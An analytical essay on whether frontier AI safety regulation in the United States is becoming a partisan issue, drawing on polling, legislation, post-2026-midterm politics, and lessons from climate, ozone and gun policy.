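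The only frontier AI laws have come from California, New York and Illinois, all states that Democrats control. Laws on outside checks have also come only from Democratic-run states. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists measures in California, Connecticut, Illinois and Virginia, although Virginia's only calls for a commission to study the idea.

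Some Republican legislators have supported frontier AI regulation. In Utah, a committee backed Doug Fiefia's disclosure bill, but the bill never reached a final vote. Looking only at enacted laws may therefore make Republican legislators seem more united against such regulation than they are.

Sponsorship is more balanced in Congress, where five of the seven main frontier AI measures had sponsors from both parties when they were introduced. The two exceptions, Schiff's licensing bill and the Sanders and Casar ban, are among the strongest. Sponsors often look for one partner from the other party to make a bill seem moderate, so bipartisan sponsorship doesn't show that either party would vote for it.

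### How the division began

Congress first approached AI with little party conflict. In 2024 House leaders appointed 12 Democrats and 12 Republicans to a task force, and all 24 endorsed its 85 recommendations. Don Beyer, a Democratic member, recalled "a real bipartisan push to do something".

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had already given Republicans a reason to object, because it combined safety reports from frontier developers with measures on discrimination, civil rights and workers. In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the order and said it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. The order had made safety tests part of a Democratic president's programme, and repealing it would remove them along with the other measures.

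The broadening meaning of "AI safety" contributed to the partisan divide. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* explains that researchers first used the term for the danger that an advanced system might pursue its own aims and destroy civilisation. The term later expanded to include biased algorithms, false information and offensive chatbot answers. Developers added guardrails against these problems, but some of the guardrails produced absurd results, such as pictures of America's founders as black. Many conservatives saw this as proof that AI companies were building their politics into their products.

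*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes how Republican leaders, in similar earlier disputes over social media, presented content moderation as biased and as a threat to free expression. A voter who had followed those disputes could easily hear "AI safety" as another name for censorship.

The two meanings of "AI safety" have little to do with each other. Elon Musk campaigned against "woke" guardrails but also supported California's SB 1047. A law requiring audits for catastrophic dangers need not regulate what a chatbot says about race or vaccines.

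Trump gave Republicans a much clearer cue. After his new administration revoked Biden's order, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". That June, the administration removed "Safety" from the name of the government's AI testing institute. In December, Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025) described an order against "woke AI" as Trump's most robust regulation of the technology so far.

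Representative Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told Mathur that Trump's hands-off approach "really set things back in Congress". Among voters, Republicans became the more supportive party in Jones's survey a month before Trump took office, so his policies as president cannot have started that change, though the election campaign or the result might have.

Democratic leaders were slower to take the other side. In December 2025, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries declined to take a position on blocking state AI laws because the matter had not yet reached the leadership. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026) found that the party still had no coherent strategy. The divisions among Democrats after the November election suggest that little had changed.

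Donors have not tied positions on AI regulation to one party either. Both large AI networks backed candidates from each party, so a Democrat who opposes AI regulation can still find campaign money, as can a Republican who favours it.

### Republicans who favour restraint

Josh Hawley is the best-known Republican advocate of strict AI rules, but there are others. Eichen and colleagues note that seventeen Republican governors opposed the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. When the idea returned in November 2025, Weigel (2025) reports in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia insisted that states keep the right to regulate AI. Conservative critics tend to talk about children, families, religion and work. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, blamed Trump's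 policy on an adviser from the technology industry whose interests differed from those of Trump's voters.

The Institute for Family Studies' own survey, *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, supports this argument. It found that Trump voters in Republican states were more supportive of candidates who would regulate AI companies and make them liable for harm. Respondents also agreed more with a message from Hawley than with one from Marc Andreessen, the investor who helped fund Leading the Future. The institute campaigns on this issue, but Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who helped write the administration's AI plan, drew a similar conclusion from an independent poll, Politico's *Poll* (2026). Ball said Republican voters were "not buying this idea that no regulation is the optimal outcome".

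Republican politicians who act on this opinion have often failed to pass their bills. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida could not get an AI "bill of rights" passed, and Fiefia's bill failed in Utah. The president's position seems to have affected which Republican bills survive more than it has affected what Republican voters want.

Trump's cue to Republicans also became less clear in November 2026, when he began talking about moderate safety rules. If Republican voters and legislators follow him, as the theory predicts, the party gap could narrow quickly. But he still opposes "robust" regulation and could change course again.

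### The pattern outside the United States

In Britain, politicians from different parties have supported strong restraint, including ControlAI's supporters and the co-sponsors of Alex Sobel's shutdown amendment. No British party leader has made opposition to AI safety part of the party's identity, so a Conservative can sign a warning without contradicting the leadership, whereas a Republican might not be able to.

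Parties in other parliaments can still divide over different AI questions, such as its effect on work. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, analysed what politicians said about AI and work in more than 1.5 million speeches given in 33 parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Mainstream and radical right parties wanted to let the technology spread without restrictions. The radical left most clearly supported restriction, while social democrats mostly favoured adoption and green parties were evenly split.

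Those speeches were about jobs rather than catastrophe, which may explain why they divided left from right while ControlAI's statement did not. Parties have argued over employers, workers and regulation for more than a century, and they can fit AI into that argument without a new cue. A British campaign against superintelligence might therefore find it harder to keep Conservative supporters if it relied mainly on fear of unemployment.

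## Would it help or harm if one party took up AI restraint?

If Democrats made AI restraint a party cause, Congress would probably vote on stricter bills, but fewer Republicans would support them. Whether advocates should want this depends largely on how soon they expect AI to become dangerous, who wins the 2028 elections, and whether Democratic pressure can change President Trump's mind.

### The case for staying nonpartisan

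Even after the Democratic victory of November 2026, most laws need some Republican votes and Trump's signature, and then have to survive later elections. In *After Enactment* (2010), the political scientists Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed federal domestic programmes from 1971 to 2003. They found that a Congress was considerably more likely to end a programme if its party make-up differed from that of the Congress that created it.

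AI policy has already changed once with the party in power, when President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order. Statutes last longer, but they can still be fragile if only one party supports them. Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act in 2022 without any Republican votes, and three years later a Republican Congress cut many of its clean energy subsidies. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 also passed without Republican votes, yet the Senate narrowly rejected its repeal in 2017, when millions of people stood to lose their health insurance. Few voters would notice the repeal of an audit requirement for AI companies, so a partisan AI law would lack that protection.

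Support from both parties can make a law last much longer. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 passed with almost no opposition, and the Conservatives kept it through 14 years in government and tightened its target in 2019. But in October 2025 their leader promised to repeal it. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an essay in favour of nonpartisanship, calls bipartisanship "an unstable equilibrium" that opponents will try to upset.

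Opponents can also more easily dismiss a warning as a party slogan once one party has adopted it. Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* (2026) reports that Innovation Council, a pro-Trump group that planned to spend $100 million on the midterms, prepared web pages calling concerns about AI safety, jobs and energy "hoaxes". The group later took the pages down.

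The essay recommends that campaigners avoid only unrelated political issues, since nobody can regulate computing power or negotiate a treaty without politics. An astronomer who had found an asteroid heading for Earth would seem less believable if she kept posting about zoning reform. Similarly, a campaigner who warns of extinction and also comments on immigration gives sceptics a reason to treat both as parts of one political agenda.

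Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argue in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that a small circle of agencies, committees and interest groups usually handles an issue in technical terms and changes policy gradually. Occasionally a crisis, a moral argument or a social movement brings the issue into open party conflict, where policy can change suddenly.

Gun control is an example of an issue that became partisan. Members of both parties voted for the Gun Control Act of 1968. In 1977 hardliners took over the National Rifle Association, which had concentrated on marksmanship and hunting, and made the right to bear arms its main cause. The parties moved apart on guns in the following decades, and so did the states. More than half now let adults carry a concealed handgun without a permit, while about 20 let courts temporarily take guns from people they consider dangerous. Congress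 banned many semi-automatic rifles for ten years in 1994 and let the ban lapse in 2004.

States could divide over frontier AI in the same way, although a strict law in one large state would have more effect outside that state than a gun law does, because developers sell the same model everywhere. The example also poses a problem for advocates of strong restraint. Experts working out of public view could write good auditing standards, but they could hardly impose a pause on one of the country's largest industries. A pause would need the kind of public fight that makes an issue partisan.

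### How climate change divided the parties

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* gives three reasons why climate change became partisan. Fossil fuel companies spent decades presenting it as a left-wing cause. The proposed remedies, such as regulation and international coordination, resembled what the left already wanted. Activists also took positions on many other subjects, which confirmed Republicans' suspicion that climate policy came with other positions they disliked.

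Research supports the first reason and gives some support to the second. In 1988 George H. W. Bush, a Republican, campaigned for president on a promise to fight the greenhouse effect, and in the late 1990s roughly half of each party's supporters told Gallup that global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats said so, compared with about four in ten Republicans. Peter Jacques, Riley Dunlap and Mark Freeman examined 141 books, published between 1972 and 2005, that were sceptical about environmental problems, and found that more than 92% had links to conservative think tanks.

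Party leaders also influenced opinion on climate change. Jon Krosnick and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the Clinton administration campaigned for a climate treaty in autumn 1997. National opinion hardly changed, but strong Democrats moved towards the administration's position and strong Republicans away from it. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula later found that climate news contained more messages from Democratic politicians than from Republicans, and that Republicans' doubts tended to grow after Democratic messages. Democrats may therefore have driven some Republicans away simply by leading on the issue.

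There is less evidence that activists' other causes were to blame. The partisan gap began to open in the 1990s, long before the Green New Deal of 2019 combined climate policy with guaranteed jobs and health care. Those other causes probably did not start the gap, though they may have widened it.

Republican support for AI rules could fall as it did for the Green New Deal. In December 2018, 64% of Republican voters supported the plan's main ideas when a survey described them without naming any politician. By April 2019, after fierce attacks on the plan and on Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, its best-known sponsor, only 44% did, according to Abel Gustafson and colleagues. Republicans who had heard the most about the plan supported it least. Republican support for AI rules in 2026 is similarly broad, but the evidence comes mostly from short survey questions, and few voters have heard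 months of attacks on a particular bill.

### Why ozone was easier

Protecting the ozone layer largely avoided this partisan division. In 1974 chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the layer, which blocks harmful sunlight. British scientists reported a seasonal hole in it over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later Ronald Reagan's administration signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit CFCs, and the Senate then approved it 83 to 0.

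Some of Reagan's officials opposed a treaty on CFCs, and a few House Republicans tried to undo the phase-out in 1995. But DuPont, the largest producer, had come to support limits and could sell substitutes. Something similar happened in December 2020, when Trump signed a law to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a newer group of chemicals that warm the climate. A Republican and a Democrat had led the bill in the Senate, manufacturers with replacements to sell supported it, and Congress attached it to a large spending bill.

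| Feature | Climate change | Ozone | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Expensive for decades | Available within years at modest cost | Specialised AI for some tasks; nothing equivalent for general use |
| Industry | Mostly resisted limits | Largest producer came to support them | Divided |
| Producers | Thousands of companies | A few chemical companies | A handful of frontier developers |
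| Evidence | Gradual warming | A measured hole and a link to skin cancer | Test results and incidents, but no catastrophe |
| Fit with older party arguments | Close | Loose | Loose for audits, close for a large new regulator |

AI has few producers, as ozone-depleting chemicals did, but like fossil fuels it has no easy substitute. Which comparison fits better also depends on the rule. An audit requirement resembles ozone protection because developers can comply and keep selling their products. A pause would threaten the industry's main business, as climate policy does for fossil fuel companies, and give developers a strong reason to make the pause look partisan.

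Bipartisanship can also work against restraint. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 to oppose any climate treaty that would limit American emissions without also limiting those of developing countries. Fear of China could also unite the parties against an AI pause. One reader of the nonpartisan essay suggested that AI safety might eventually split nationalists from internationalists instead of left from right. Such a split would fit the polls in which Republicans were more reluctant to coordinate AI rules with other countries.

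### The case for letting a party lead

Politicians may ignore an issue that no party has made its own. In April 2026, *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists* (Wilkins, 2026) described a Financial Times report that strategists were telling Democratic candidates not to antagonise pro-AI groups. "In a lot of cases it is going to be easier to say nothing," said Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser. Polls already showed that most voters in both parties wanted stronger rules. *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that, as late as September, neither party was willing to use the public's distrust of AI companies in the midterm campaign.

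In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely argues that advocates worry too much about party conflict. Lovely writes that when a policy is truly popular, a politician who adopts it looks better and the policy looks no worse. The other party then has to change its position or lose votes. Partisan figures also have many of the largest audiences, so advocates who avoid them give up much of their chance to make AI matter to voters. Lovely favours supporting right-wing groups for the same reason.

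Lovely's examples support the argument only in part:

- **Tariffs.** Lovely says Trump backed down under partisan criticism. Trump did suspend many new tariffs in April 2025, a week after announcing them, but turmoil in the bond market was a more immediate cause. That November he cut tariffs on beef, coffee and other foods days after Democrats had won several elections by campaigning on prices, which fits Lovely's account better.
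- **Minneapolis.** Lovely also credits partisan criticism for Trump's retreat from what the post calls the city's "occupation", but does not separate its effect from that of other pressures.
- **The border.** Lovely observes that Republican criticism of Biden's unpopular border policy did not make him want a looser one. Biden in fact restricted asylum claims in June 2024, as the argument would predict. But four months earlier Senate Republicans had blocked a border bill that one of their own senators had negotiated, after Trump urged them to reject it.
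- **Flock cameras.** When Bernie Sanders opposed these cameras, which read number plates, many right-wing social media users said they disliked Sanders but agreed with him. People who choose to reply to a post are not a sample of Republican voters.

The border bill shows a weakness in the argument, which is that a party that gains votes from a problem may prefer to leave it unsolved until the next election. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported in June 2026 that House Democrats were likely to oppose the Great American AI Act, partly because they did not want to give Republicans a win before the midterms.

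Tariffs also raised prices that voters paid every week, but hardly anyone has felt the danger of losing control of AI. The Green New Deal suggests that support for a policy can fall quickly when voters know it mainly from a survey. Lovely's argument is therefore stronger for widely felt harms, or after a serious AI incident, than for a ban on a technology that does not yet exist. Lovely accepts that it will be extremely hard to get Trump to do anything he thinks would hurt the stock market.

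Parties add their other aims to the bills they take up. Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter plan would require government testing of high-risk AI systems, but it would also make AI companies recognise unions and stay out of banking, retail and social media, according to Broadband Breakfast. A Republican who wanted only the testing would have to accept the other requirements or vote no.

Safety may also lose priority within such a coalition. In March 2026 Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed banning new data centres until Congress passed laws on AI safety, jobs and electricity prices. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* noted that Sanders spoke at length about extinction when they announced the bill, while Ocasio-Cortez used "existential" for problems such as deepfakes and electricity costs. The article cited Anton Leicht, a policy analyst who expects environmental and labour groups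 to win most disputes over priorities because they have more members and larger lobbies. Even so, it concluded that AI populism might be the only way to get any attention for the risk of extinction.

Some advocates think the safety movement should have joined the left much earlier. One critic of the nonpartisan essay argued that safety-minded people who distrusted the left went to work for AI companies and helped them race. The essay's defender replied that much of the left considers AI a scam that does not work, and so has little reason to restrain it.

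### Democrats after the election

On 4 November 2026, the day after the midterms, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wrote that the "top of the Democratic agenda on day 1" should include a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Ansari was an original sponsor of the Sanders and Casar bill, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Greg Casar reposted the message and added "Yes!", according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. In September, Wu (2026) had reported in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that progressives also wanted potential presidential candidates to make the ban a priority.

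The party's leaders have not gone that far. Chuck Schumer's office promised comprehensive legislation on AI's risks to security, workers and consumers that would keep America "at the forefront of innovation". WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* quotes Senator John Hickenlooper calling the next two years an "audition" in which Democrats must deliver on affordability, accountability and AI safety. He wants outside evaluations and a single committee to coordinate the work. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming House committee leaders are lobbying against a similar panel to protect their own powers.

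Democrats have not adopted a pause or a ban on AI as a party, but they are closer to agreeing that AI is a good issue on which to oppose Trump. The Tech Oversight Project (2025) told them that holding technology companies to account was "a cudgel against MAGA Republicans". Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group that spent $6.5 million on the midterms, has since begun a $1.1 million research project on how to talk to voters about AI. Rob Flaherty, one of its founders, said that voters had not known whom to trust at the start of the campaign, but that Democrats now had the lead. At the same party conference, the data analyst David Shor called AI a rare issue on which voters of both parties want regulation (Associated Press' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026)). If Shor is right, Democrats can gain votes from the issue, but so could a Republican who broke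 with Trump.

### Republicans reconsider

Some Republicans are already looking for common ground. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas said after the election that he hoped the two parties could agree in the new Congress on "addressing catastrophic risk". *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, who chairs a House committee with power over technology bills and opposes slowing AI, said in October that he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, has also distanced himself from Trump's support for the industry.

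The Alliance for a Better Future is trying to widen this opening. It began in March 2026 with a planned budget of at least $10 million for the year, and its policy council includes representatives of the Heritage Foundation and the Institute for Family Studies. The council's chair, Brad Littlejohn, writes in *Fighting for a Better Future* (2026) that conservative AI policy hardly existed until recently. Many of the roughly two dozen people now working on it first came together in 2025 to fight the proposed ban on state AI laws.

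In *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026), the Alliance told Republicans that siding with large technology companies over families was "politically toxic". It said 83% of likely voters were concerned about AI development, and that Republican primary voters overwhelmingly supported basic guardrails. The figures come from an advocacy group, and voters' concern about AI does not mean a Republican will lose votes by opposing a bill.

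The NBC exit poll better shows how much the issue mattered to voters. MeriTalk reports that 39% of Republicans called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, compared with 65% of Democrats. The Republican share is large enough to interest a Republican politician, but the question did not cover what voters wanted done.

The Alliance and the progressives want different laws. The Alliance hopes America will win the AI race with trustworthy products, and it talks mainly about children, workers and families. It could plausibly join Democrats in defending state laws or making developers liable for harm, but it has shown no interest in a general pause. Its allegiance is also disputed. Gage lists it as an ally of Leading the Future, the industry's network, and reports that it spent about $2 million on three Republican Senate candidates, all of whom lost. That label is hard to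 reconcile with the Alliance's launch statement, in which it attacked technology companies for spending heavily to escape regulation.

### Two routes for one bill

Lori Trahan's audit bill had the Republican Jay Obernolte as a co-sponsor in July, but he did not co-sponsor the November revision, which would leave stricter state laws in force. According to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026), Obernolte still hoped in late November to pass the July version before Democrats took over the House. Some Democrats had feared since October that Republicans would use the last weeks before the handover to push through a bill they preferred.

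Compromise bills have passed on very partisan subjects. In June 2022, a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas, Congress passed its most important gun law in nearly 30 years with the votes of 15 Republican senators. The law tightened background checks for buyers under 21 but left out the higher minimum age for buying semi-automatic rifles that House Democrats had voted for. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that the filibuster will also favour bipartisan AI proposals such as the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act.

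Suppose advocates can spend the next two years on either a partisan push for a strict bill, which would let the government block dangerous models, or a bipartisan deal for a modest bill, which would require audits and incident reports. In this invented example, the strict bill is worth 10 points if it is in force and the modest bill is worth 4. Each figure in the table is the chance that a law is in force multiplied by its value.

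| Period | Partisan push | Bipartisan deal |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 and 2028 | 10% × 10 = 1.0 | 40% × 4 = 1.6 |
| After 2028, if Democrats control Congress and the presidency | 70% × 10 = 7.0 | 5.8 |
| After 2028, if Republicans do | 5% × 10 = 0.5 | 35% × 4 = 1.4 |

The figure of 5.8 assumes that a Democratic government has a 50% chance of passing the strict law even after a deal, which contributes 5 points. If the strict law does not pass, there is a 40% chance that the modest law is in force, which adds 0.8. The strict law is less likely to pass than after a partisan push because legislators who have just passed a compromise may feel they have dealt with the problem.

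If the danger will arrive before 2029, the bipartisan deal is better whoever wins the next election. If only the years after 2028 matter, the partisan push is better as long as Democrats have more than a 43% chance of winning. If both periods matter equally, that chance has to exceed 71%. The partisan push therefore makes more sense for people who expect a Democratic victory and several more years of warning, while people who expect dangerous systems very soon have more reason to compromise. This is a difficulty for campaigners who expect the danger soonest and also demand the strictest limits, but they could reply that audits would do almost nothing to prevent it. If the modest bill were worth 1 point instead of 4, the partisan push would be better even if the danger arrived before 2029.

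Trump's reaction matters just as much. With the original numbers, the partisan push becomes the better choice before 2029 if the chance of a strict law rises from 10% to more than 16%. So if Lovely is right that pressure moves Trump, even a small effect could justify the push. But if pressure makes Trump and other Republicans more hostile, the push could also destroy the modest bill's chances.

Advocates can try both routes at once. A popular strict bill may persuade companies and Republicans to accept a modest one, and Hashim thinks the size of the Democratic majorities has already reduced the need to compromise. The strategy works only if Democrats will accept the compromise when it comes. A leader who wants to campaign against Republican inaction in 2028 might refuse, leaving the country with neither law. A compromise would at least begin to build the federal expertise that a stricter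 law would need later, which is also Leicht's argument for the Great American AI Act.

### Advice to campaigners

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* recommends that safety organisations take no position on other issues, that people in public roles keep their other causes to themselves, and that the movement cultivate champions in both parties. Lovely and several funders would also have separate groups for the left and the right.

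Good evidence supports avoiding unrelated endorsements. The science journal Nature endorsed Biden for president in 2020. In a later experiment with more than 4,000 Americans, Floyd Zhang (2023) told some participants about the endorsement. Trump supporters who learned of it trusted Nature much less and were less likely to request its articles on COVID-19 vaccines, while Biden supporters' trust hardly changed. A safety organisation that endorsed a presidential candidate could expect a similar loss of trust among the opponent's supporters.

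Under the essay's approach, groups could still endorse candidates based on AI safety. These endorsements could do similar damage if nearly all of them went to one party, but a group that never rewards its supporters in elections gives up much of its influence.

The rule about personal opinions has less support. A reader of the essay pointed to Richard Stallman, the free software campaigner, who comments on dozens of subjects but clearly takes climate change seriously. The reply was that Stallman's manner had repeatedly hurt his own cause. Neither anecdote shows how much a scientist's posts about housing affect a senator's view of AI, and the effect is probably small.

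Messengers whom a party's voters trust can help persuade them even after an issue has become partisan. Matthew Goldberg and colleagues (2021) tested a month of online advertisements in which conservatives and other trusted figures spoke to Republicans about climate change. Republicans' acceptance of climate science rose by several percentage points in the two congressional districts where the ads ran.

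Such champions may lose elections over it. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina who had proposed a carbon tax, lost his 2010 primary with 29% of the vote, though he had annoyed conservatives on other subjects too. Doug Fiefia of Utah, by contrast, beat a sitting Republican state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, four months after the White House opposed his frontier AI bill, according to Broadband Breakfast. One local primary is weak evidence, but it suggests that Republican voters have not yet begun to punish support for AI rules the way they came to punish support for climate policy.

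Advocates of AI restraint from the left and right can also appear together. In September 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, held a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026) lists Sanders, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon among the scheduled speakers. Such an event makes it harder to dismiss warnings about AI as a Democratic slogan, although the speakers might not agree on a bill.

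If conservatives and progressives campaign through separate groups, one can talk about family and faith and the other about workers and corporate power, and neither has to please the other's supporters. Public First runs one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans, and its nonprofit arm announced a $15 million project in July to win over conservatives, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Lovely doubts that groups will turn down a donor for also funding the other side, since corporations have long given to both parties.

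Separate groups become a liability if one looks like a front. Humans First, which opposes data centres, has a well-known right-wing activist, Amy Kremer, as its public face and calls itself a conservative movement. Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026), a hostile article in a conservative outlet, called that description a lie. It cited records naming employees of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, as the group's first staff, and cited reports that the Center had lent the group money to start. It also pointed out that a Green Party chapter had helped to organise one of the group's protests.

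The article gave conservatives a reason to ignore the group, though none of this shows that Kremer's views are insincere, and the Center for AI Safety is not a Democratic organisation. The group could have weakened the attack by publishing its origins and funding from the start. A group that conservatives build themselves is less exposed to this charge, and is also freer to decide that it wants protection for children but not a pause.
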